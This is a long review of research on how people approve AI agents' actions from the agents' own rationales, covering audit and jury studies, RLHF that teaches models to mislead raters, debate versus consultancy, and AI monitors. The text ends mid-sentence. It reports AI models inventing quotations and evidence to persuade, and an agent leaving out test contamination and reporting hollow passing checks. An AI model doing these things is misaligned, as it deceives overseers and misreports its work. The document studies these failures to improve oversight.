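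Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, studied the people who sign off other auditors' work. A junior auditor records the client's explanation and the supporting evidence in a working paper, and a more senior reviewer approves the paper or asks for more work. The reviewer judges the client's explanation second-hand, much as an approver may judge an agent's description of a system she has not inspected. An auditor makes the equivalent of a false approval by accepting an innocent explanation when the financial statements contain a material error.

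Ballou's participants were financial services specialists from two international accounting firms. Some had to write review notes, the usual list of deficiencies for the junior auditor to fix. Some received an aid designed to help them recall relevant knowledge. The aid reduced the risk of wrongly accepting the client's explanation, but having to write notes increased it. When reviewers had both, the effects cancelled out. Ballou suggests that writing notes took up attention the reviewers needed for judging the explanation. Requiring written comments can therefore make a review worse even if it looks more thorough.

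Ballou also cites research by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers recalled more information that conflicted with the junior auditor's conclusion than agreed with it. This is a reason to expect a separate reviewer to do better than an author checking their own work.

The order of the arguments may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In Koonce's experiment, auditors seemed less convinced by the innocent cause if they explained it first and then argued against it. Chung cites an earlier study by Hoch in which arguing against a prediction lowered people's estimates only if they did it first. Koonce's auditors also found it much harder to begin with the counter-explanation, so difficulty may account for part of the result.

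These experiments are more relevant to approval than the jury studies, because trained professionals made the kind of judgement they make at work. But they had no real client and faced no lawsuit if they were wrong.

### One presenter or two

Someone who has seen many similar cases forms an expectation before reading the next one. In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether such an expectation has less influence when two opposed people present the evidence. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes the experiment in detail. Student judges heard 50 short statements about a tavern brawl and decided whether a man who had fought back had acted lawfully. For some judges, one person read out all 50. For others, a "prosecutor" read the 25 statements damaging to the man and a "defence lawyer" read the 25 favourable to him.

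The researchers led half of the judges to expect guilt by first reading them a series of cases in which most of the conduct was unlawful. Among these judges, significantly more found the man guilty after hearing a single presenter. Among the other judges, the number of presenters made no significant difference. All the judges heard the same statements from both sides, so the experiment tested the effect of who presents the two sides, not the effect of hearing only one.

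Diamond and Zeisel (1977), reviewing the book *Procedural Justice*, suggest as an explanation that a judge expects opposed lawyers to be partisan and discounts what they say, but may assume that a single presenter is balanced and become less critical. An agent that lists the arguments for and against its own proposal might benefit from the same assumption. Approvers will usually expect the opposite of what the student judges expected, since most of the requests they have seen were harmless.

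Damaska points out that the experiment had no independent standard for the right verdict, so the judges who followed their expectation may have been correct. This objection also applies to approvers. Their trust in an agent may be well founded, and a procedure that removed it would then cause needless refusals. Damaska also notes that the judges had to take every statement as true, so what they heard was closer to closing arguments than to evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a second presenter helps people detect a false statement.

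A related experiment in the same book tested whether advocates search harder than neutral investigators, as Dewatripont and Tirole later argued on theoretical grounds. Participants played lawyers who bought facts with points. Some were rewarded for helping the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and others for winning. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, those rewarded for winning bought more facts. They also slanted their presentation less when the opposing lawyer was rewarded for winning too. Diamond and Zeisel suspect that a lawyer who expects an opponent to reveal an awkward fact prefers to mention it first.

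If agents adapted in this way, a critic could improve the rationale before raising any objection. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that the extra searching would carry over to real practice, because each participant had a single case. A busy lawyer might neglect an unpromising case and work on one that is easier to win.

### When a weak objection strengthens the case for approval

Hearing the other side can also make people more confident in the first. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute in turn. A second case that independent raters considered weakly favourable to its own side often increased confidence in the first side, and was more likely to do so when the first case was strong. The researchers propose that people compare a case with a demanding standard, which can change, and count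 a case that falls short as evidence for the other side.

A counter-memo, a written case against approval by someone who did not write the rationale, could make an approver more confident if its objections are weak. Suppose an approver reads a persuasive rationale for a database change and is 80% sure that the change is safe. She then reads a counter-memo whose only objection is that the new column names are inconsistent. She might now be 90% sure, even though inconsistent names are, if anything, a small reason to refuse.

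Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that such a response can be rational. In their experiment, two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One wanted a judge to believe that the average length was above five inches, the other that it was below, and each could show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick from the first contestant seems to suggest a high average, but if it is the longest available, nearly all the others would have to be five or six inches long for the average to exceed five.

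The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, then acted as judges. Two-thirds expected the contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other participants, it stayed at 50.1.

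Most of these people made a substantial allowance for the speaker's interest, unlike the students in the jury experiments. The task made this easier because participants knew how strong the evidence could be and had just thought about what each contestant would choose to show. The reader of a rationale rarely knows what the best possible evidence would look like. Barnett and colleagues also note that they measured people's expectations without manipulating them, so some other difference between the groups might explain the result.

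Reasoning about a speaker's motives may not be the only cause. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* describes experiments from 2011 in which people estimated, for example, how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read about one weak reason for the change gave lower estimates than people who read about none, even though others rated the same reason as favourable. Barnett and colleagues mention that people who focus on one weak cause may fail to think of others, which would explain the result without any suspicion of the speaker.

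Burns, Pothos and White (2025) found that people give negative arguments more weight than positive ones across a variety of tasks, which gives objections one advantage. Their paper, *Dwelling on the Bad*, reanalysed three earlier studies and reported two new experiments. Heiman's auditors also responded to additional alternatives regardless of their strength. But they were considering different causes of an accounting problem, not a weak case from an opponent, so their behaviour doesn't contradict the finding of McKenzie and colleagues.

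Whether a weak objection should reassure an approver depends on who made it. If a capable critic has examined everything and found only inconsistent column names, the proposal is probably safer than it first appeared. The same objection means much less from a critic who had no access to the important evidence, such as one working from the same faulty records as Grigorev's agent. An approver who doesn't know the critic lacked this evidence will be too reassured by the objection.

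## Experiments on people who check AI work from the AI's own account

The students in the jury experiments leaned toward whichever side they had read. Someone who checks an AI system's work also reads mostly one side, but can often look at the work itself. Recent experiments have measured how many mistakes these checkers catch and what difference the system's explanation makes.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

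Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Some answers included an explanation, a paragraph of supporting facts like those chatbots usually give, and some included links to sources.

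| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the levels of agreement themselves.

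Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. If agreement counts as approval, they reduced wrongful refusals and increased false approvals. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. But if a false approval is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the explanations did more harm than good. For someone approving database commands, the ratio is probably much higher.

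When there were no sources, participants could not tell justifications for right answers from justifications for wrong ones, rating them 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from about two-thirds with a bare answer to 28%.

Sources were more useful, since they lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised agreement with right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which an agent's citations may not be.

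Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, against 83% for consistent explanations). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If the result holds, a model that writes more consistent explanations without making fewer errors will be harder to check.

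In a smaller preliminary study, 16 people questioned ChatGPT directly. Each answered three questions, then tried again with suggested prompts, including one that asked ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but most of their first answers were already right, which left little room for improvement. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

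### Reviewing an agent's finished work

An agent that has worked for several minutes leaves a record much longer than a one-paragraph answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people review such records, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

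In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and a participant who read this believed it, although the cart held two.

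In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether the answers from finished tasks were correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

People who accepted wrong answers most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can plan to look up a price and then read the wrong line. The flowchart showed the plan most prominently and the details least. Participants did catch some errors by noticing a missing step in the process.

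The third study compared Magentic-UI's normal display with a new one that added a checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Normal display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
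| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary. Participants who caught an error were 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.67, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign means the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

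The 95% interval for accuracy, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study could not settle whether the new display helps people judge correctly. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence were calculated as if every judgement were independent, but the same person often made several, so the real uncertainty is greater.

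The 73% and 77% correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from sound answers they no longer rejected. As far as the sample can show, the new display did not change the number of false approvals but made people more confident in them.

Its design may explain why. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's record, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. The display therefore made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday work.

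Samples of 12 can show that experienced users make a certain kind of mistake and how they justify it, but they are too small to establish how common the mistake is or how much a new design reduces it.

### How training can favour convincing accounts

To train a language model on human feedback, developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. If raters prefer confident or detailed text whether or not it is right, the reward model learns that preference.

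*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of what can follow. Suppose a model can write three kinds of rationale, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and surface appeal 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward is 60% quality and 40% appeal:

- first kind: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- second kind: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- third kind: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

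The third kind has the lowest quality and the highest reward. If the untrained model rarely writes it, the developer may not notice the problem, because the reward ranks the two common kinds correctly.

Strong selection makes the rare third kind of response more likely to be returned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a simple form of selection in which a model writes many candidate responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If 1% of candidates are of the third kind, the chance that at least one appears among 100 candidates, and that the model therefore returns one, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

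Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training leads people to approve more wrong answers. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages and defend the answers, or to write programs. They used two reward models for the questions. For the programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown people mostly checked programs with simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage at hand, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

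Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people accepted far more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort.

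The trained question-answering models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model gave no rationale, but its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Training on approval can change the work as well as the description of it, so inspecting the diff does not fully protect reviewers.

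The figures need a large qualification, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages short. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can hardly earn more reward by answering correctly, so it learns to give answers that sound correct.

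Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups, using a newer model and the full passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as reward rose. They did not repair the other set-ups or repeat the tests on people. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack the time to check long documents.

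The false-approval rates still describe real people judging real output. They are poor evidence about the effect of ordinary training, but better evidence about training in which the reward does not depend on whether claims are true. An approver who reads only the rationale gives this kind of feedback, which could drive the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues predict.

A more recent experiment made persuasion the explicit goal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror, and the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10%, the prosecutors invented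 about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward neither required nor discouraged fabrication. Combining penalties for misconduct with instructions and examples of acceptable persuasion produced the best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness.

A sceptical juror provoked more fabrication than a neutral one. One of the AI models fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against the sceptical one. In the model of an approver who commits to a 90% rule, a tougher standard forces the applicant to supply better evidence, but that applicant cannot fake results. If an applicant can fake them, a tougher standard may only produce more convincing fabrications. It is uncertain how far this carries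 over to approvals, because the juror was not a person and developers do not normally reward coding agents directly for changing someone's mind.

### What an agent's report leaves out

A report can also mislead through omission. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test AI monitors, programs that look through an agent's work for decisions a person should check. It contains three sets of 100 software cases:

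- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a task description. The monitor has to notice where the code makes an important choice that the description no longer settles.
- **Silent changes.** They altered five behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests did not detect. The monitor has to find the departures from the description.
- **Real objections.** They took sessions between developers and coding agents and cut each one just before the developer objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that caused the objection.

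Eight language models acted as monitors. When reading the raw record, the best model cited a relevant piece of evidence for 55% of the real objections. The researchers then reorganised the record into a graph that links each action to the request behind it and the evidence of what happened. All eight models did better with the graph, and the best reached 61%.

The researchers audited the failures of three monitors on the real objections. In every failure, the monitor had not recognised which decision mattered, even though it had the complete evidence. People may have the same difficulty with a long record, and they have less time to read it.

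False alarms were also a serious problem. In a separate test on real sessions, one monitor using the reorganised record flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a person's attention, but also 84% of those that did not. Another flagged 54% of the sessions that needed attention and 16% of those that did not. An approver would soon learn to ignore the first monitor, while the second would miss almost half of the sessions she needed to see.

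Sun and colleagues also gave five research tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent compared ways of training a classifier. It recommended the best candidate, which got 90 of 120 test cases right, against 86 for the original, and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. It didn't mention that 8 of the 80 extra training examples were altered copies of test cases, which made the comparison unfair. In another task, the agent reported that checks of a connection to an outside service had passed, but they passed only because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

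The score and the passed checks were real, so an approver who verified each statement in the reports would have found nothing wrong. To find the problems, she would have had to ask where the extra examples came from, or whether the service had replied.

When the researchers reran the same tasks with a review procedure that made the agent inspect the underlying evidence before reporting, it disclosed both problems. At least some omissions therefore happen because an agent has not checked the evidence, and requiring it to check can help even without a separate critic. The evidence is thin, because the researchers chose tasks that reproduced known failures and ran each one once with the procedure and once without. No human approvers took part, so the tests do not show whether better disclosure leads to better decisions.

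### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's rationale can be accurate and complete without giving the real cause of its choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. Jingyi Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and may then give users unjustified confidence or hide how a system fails.

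A language model's explanation can differ from the actual reason for its answer because the model writes explanations in the same way as any other text. Nothing in that process makes it inspect the computation behind its earlier choice. In Kim's main experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked why it was correct, for both right and wrong answers. The explanations could not have been the reason for the answers, because the researchers had already chosen the answers. Participants still rated the explanations for right and wrong answers as equally good justifications.

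Wei and colleagues collected claims that their prosecutor models had invented at different stages of training, then asked the models whether each claim was true according to the evidence. Models from later stages were worse at recognising the same inventions, even though the inventions had become more obvious over training. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. The prosecutor argued for conviction by citing supposed facts about the case, but training had rewarded it for being believed, whether or not those facts were true. By the end of training, asking the model to confirm its own claims was a poor way to check them.

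This experiment tested whether models recognise false facts, which is not quite the same as whether they report the causes of their behaviour. To test faithfulness directly, a tester changes something that might influence the model and checks whether the explanation mentions it. For example, the tester could add a note that the user's manager prefers the faster option. If the agent then switches to that option but gives only technical reasons, its explanation is unfaithful.

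Faithfulness may not matter much for a single approval. To judge whether a command is safe, an approver needs to know what it will delete and whether a backup exists, not why the agent proposed it. The agent's real reasons matter more when she uses its explanation to predict its behaviour. If it says it chose a command because it had confirmed the backup, she may assume it always confirms backups and stop checking. Such assumptions seem common. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly a description of how it had reached its answers.

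### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an agent's rationale with a neutral description of the same action. Kim's bare-answer condition comes closest, but removing the explanation also removed useful facts, such as the population figures for Brazil. Both displays in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied on the agent's own record. Wen and colleagues compared models' output before and after training, but included no account from anyone else. Higher rates of false approval could therefore come from the agent's framing, or from any fluent text that makes people feel informed.

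An experiment that compares approvers with and without the agent's rationale needs a third group to separate these causes. This group would see the same commands with a neutral description of about the same length. If the rationale led to more false approvals than the neutral description, the cause would be the agent's framing, and someone else should write the account. If the two texts led to equally many false approvals, and to more than the command alone, people would probably be reading the text instead of the command. Changing the author would then help little, and it would be better to make approvers examine the command first.

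The neutral description would be hard to write, because choosing which effects to mention is itself a form of framing. A program could avoid much of this by filling in a fixed list of required disclosures from the live system. The same commands could also be used in experiments that add a second adviser or test approvers for drift.

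## Experiments comparing one AI advocate with two

Researchers have already run experiments that add a second adviser, but they designed them for a different problem, called scalable oversight. The problem is how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. To test whether the opponent helps, researchers compare such debates with sessions in which the judge hears only one system. These one-system sessions closely resemble an approval step.

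### How the set-ups work

A consultancy session begins with a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. The judge records which answer seems right and how likely it is to be correct. The researchers then give one of the answers to an adviser, the consultant, who must defend it whether or not it is correct. The assigned answer is correct half the time. The consultant argues for a few rounds, and the judge can usually ask questions between rounds. The judge then chooses an answer and states their confidence again.

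Debate follows the same steps with two equally well-informed advisers who defend opposite answers. Each can attack the other's claims and present evidence that the other left out. Open consultancy uses a single adviser but lets it choose which answer to defend, much as an agent chooses which command to propose.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The same is true of an approver who reads only the agent's rationale. Her only account comes from a party that knows more than she does and argues for one outcome, and she has to guess what it left out. For a judge, siding with a wrong consultant is equivalent to a false approval, and rejecting a right one to a wrongful refusal.

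Assigned consultants, however, are wrong half the time, far more often than real agents. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a deliberately bad case, meant to imitate what training on human feedback might produce when raters can't tell true answers from false ones. Making the consultant equally likely to defend either answer also kept the comparison with debate fair.

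Because the consultants in these experiments are wrong so often, judges' average accuracy makes one-sided advice look worse than it would in ordinary work, where far fewer proposals are wrong. But an approver who has watched an agent succeed hundreds of times probably questions it less than these judges question a consultant, so she may miss a larger share of its mistakes. Looking separately at how judges respond to right and wrong consultants is therefore more informative than looking at their average accuracy.

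### Stories the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

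When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 lied poorly at the time, which may explain why judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It also quoted much less useful evidence than the human advisers did. The comparisons are somewhat loose because the researchers added consultancy and AI advisers months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

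Within a few months, AI advisers had become better advocates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements and were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

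In 74% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none came they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. An approver likewise can't tell whether an agent that attaches no test results is hiding them or has none. Even in debates, judges who questioned the advisers were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. A box for follow-up questions on an approval screen may therefore help less than its designers expect.

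Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using language models as judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because selecting persuasive arguments helped wrong consultants more than right ones. In debates, persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more, so the judges became more accurate. If people respond the same way, relying on an agent's rationale alone will become riskier as agents learn to write more persuasive ones.

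These experiments suited debate unusually well because the judge could not read the story, the opposing debater could quote the missing passage, and the software guaranteed that the quote was real. Khan and colleagues expect that without this guarantee, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. An approver can usually open the diff, but has no such guarantee for an AI's claim that a backup exists unless someone builds a tool to check it.

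### Questions on which people already had a view

Approvers usually start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite sources. There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

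Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The average change with consultancy was small, but accuracy changed a great deal within groups of sessions sorted by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with its answer beforehand.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first opinion | Sessions | Judges who sided with the consultant at the end |
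|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 81.1% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 140 | 50.7% |

The last row covers judges who began with the correct answer and then heard a consultant argue against it. Only 49.3% stayed correct.

Adding up the rows shows that the consultant swayed judges about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The share of judges on its side rose from 62% to 84% when it was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The starting shares show that judges had some ability to tell true claims from false ones before they heard anyone. Approver capture would produce this pattern in a single decision, but the result doesn't show whether anyone's standards changed.

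Debate protected correct opinions better than consultancy did. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. These judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Because each person judged several claims, the 448 sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would.

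Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by showing each person only one session. Their five experiments, with 507 people, covered scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

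Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The groups' different starting levels make this comparison less clear than it looks. A larger share of the consultancy group had a correct general view of the topic (60%, against 51% in the debate group). The debate group also began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it could have improved somewhat just by guessing again. The final scores differ by only 9 points, and groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

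The changes of mind are better evidence than the final scores. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) corrected themselves, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong answer. If people had just guessed again, both groups would have switched at the same rate. In consultancy the two rates were about equal, with 16 of the 39 who were wrong (41%) correcting themselves and 18 of the 41 who were right (44%) giving up the correct answer.

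Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, also rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68). An organisation that used its approvers' confidence as a sign of careful review would have preferred consultancy.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on a question they answered before the debate, but the result was not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues did not run a matching test with a consultant, which would show whether one-sided advice also changes answers to related questions. If it did, the misleading effect would extend beyond a single case, a small step toward drift.

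### An adviser who is usually right

None of these judges faced an adviser with a good record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary approval in *Confirmation bias*. They used a model that was right 75% of the time and told people that it was mostly but not always correct. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, including a belief that the model is probably right.

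In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with the model and answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

Those who read both arguments finished with 73% correct and the others with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting the model's own answer every time would have scored 75%. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. However, people who had read both arguments stated less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they put less trust in a model that was usually correct.

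Each person received one question that the model had answered wrongly, and only 72 of the 192 people ended with the correct answer. Combined with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that people accepted about 62% of the model's wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones. The model's inconsistency contributed to many of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer during the discussion. In another 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A model that contradicts itself less would give people fewer chances to find the correct answer in these ways.

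In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and supporting argument, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. Ten other people, who used only web searches and never saw the model's answers, also averaged 73%. That group is very small, but two of its members scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

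After their research, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who received a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of a conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims supporting it.

Approvers could easily make the same mistake, because research that starts from the agent's account tends to cover only what that account mentions. An approver could have confirmed the reasons Grigorev's agent gave for using Terraform without learning that the command would delete a live database.

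Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Debate's success in the earlier experiments therefore may not carry over to agents that choose their own proposals and are usually right.

### When a language model judges

An organisation might have a second model judge proposals before a person sees them. Debate has worked less reliably with model judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debates and from 84% to 77% after consultancies. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while Gemma 3, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debaters but could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

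In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested an arrangement closer to an approval step. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a second condition, a critic also assessed the solution. This critic was free to agree, unlike an assigned debater, who has to attack the solution even when it is correct.

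Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models. In three, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected roughly the same share of correct solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference and was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairings also checked the work much less often once a critic had responded, and summarised the objection as an opinion when they should have tested it.

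Five pairings are too few to establish exactly when a critic helps, but they suggest measuring two things before relying on one, namely whether the critic detects errors the judge misses and whether the judge still checks the work after reading the criticism. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If the same is true of people, a short counter-memo could replace a full debate.

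### When opposition is worth its cost

A critic that objects to sound proposals may cause an approver to refuse some of them. Recchia and colleagues describe this effect in experiments by Kenton and colleagues that used weak language models as judges. Adding an opponent to an open consultant improved the judges' decisions when the consultant was wrong but made them worse when it was right. Two studies, one by Recchia and colleagues and one by Elasky and colleagues, found no such loss. They show that the trade-off is avoidable, but an organisation can't assume that its own critic avoids it.

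Whether a critic is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of proposals that are unsound. Suppose the critic lowers the approval rate for unsound proposals by a, and raises the refusal rate for sound ones by b. If a false approval does k times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the critic reduces total harm when

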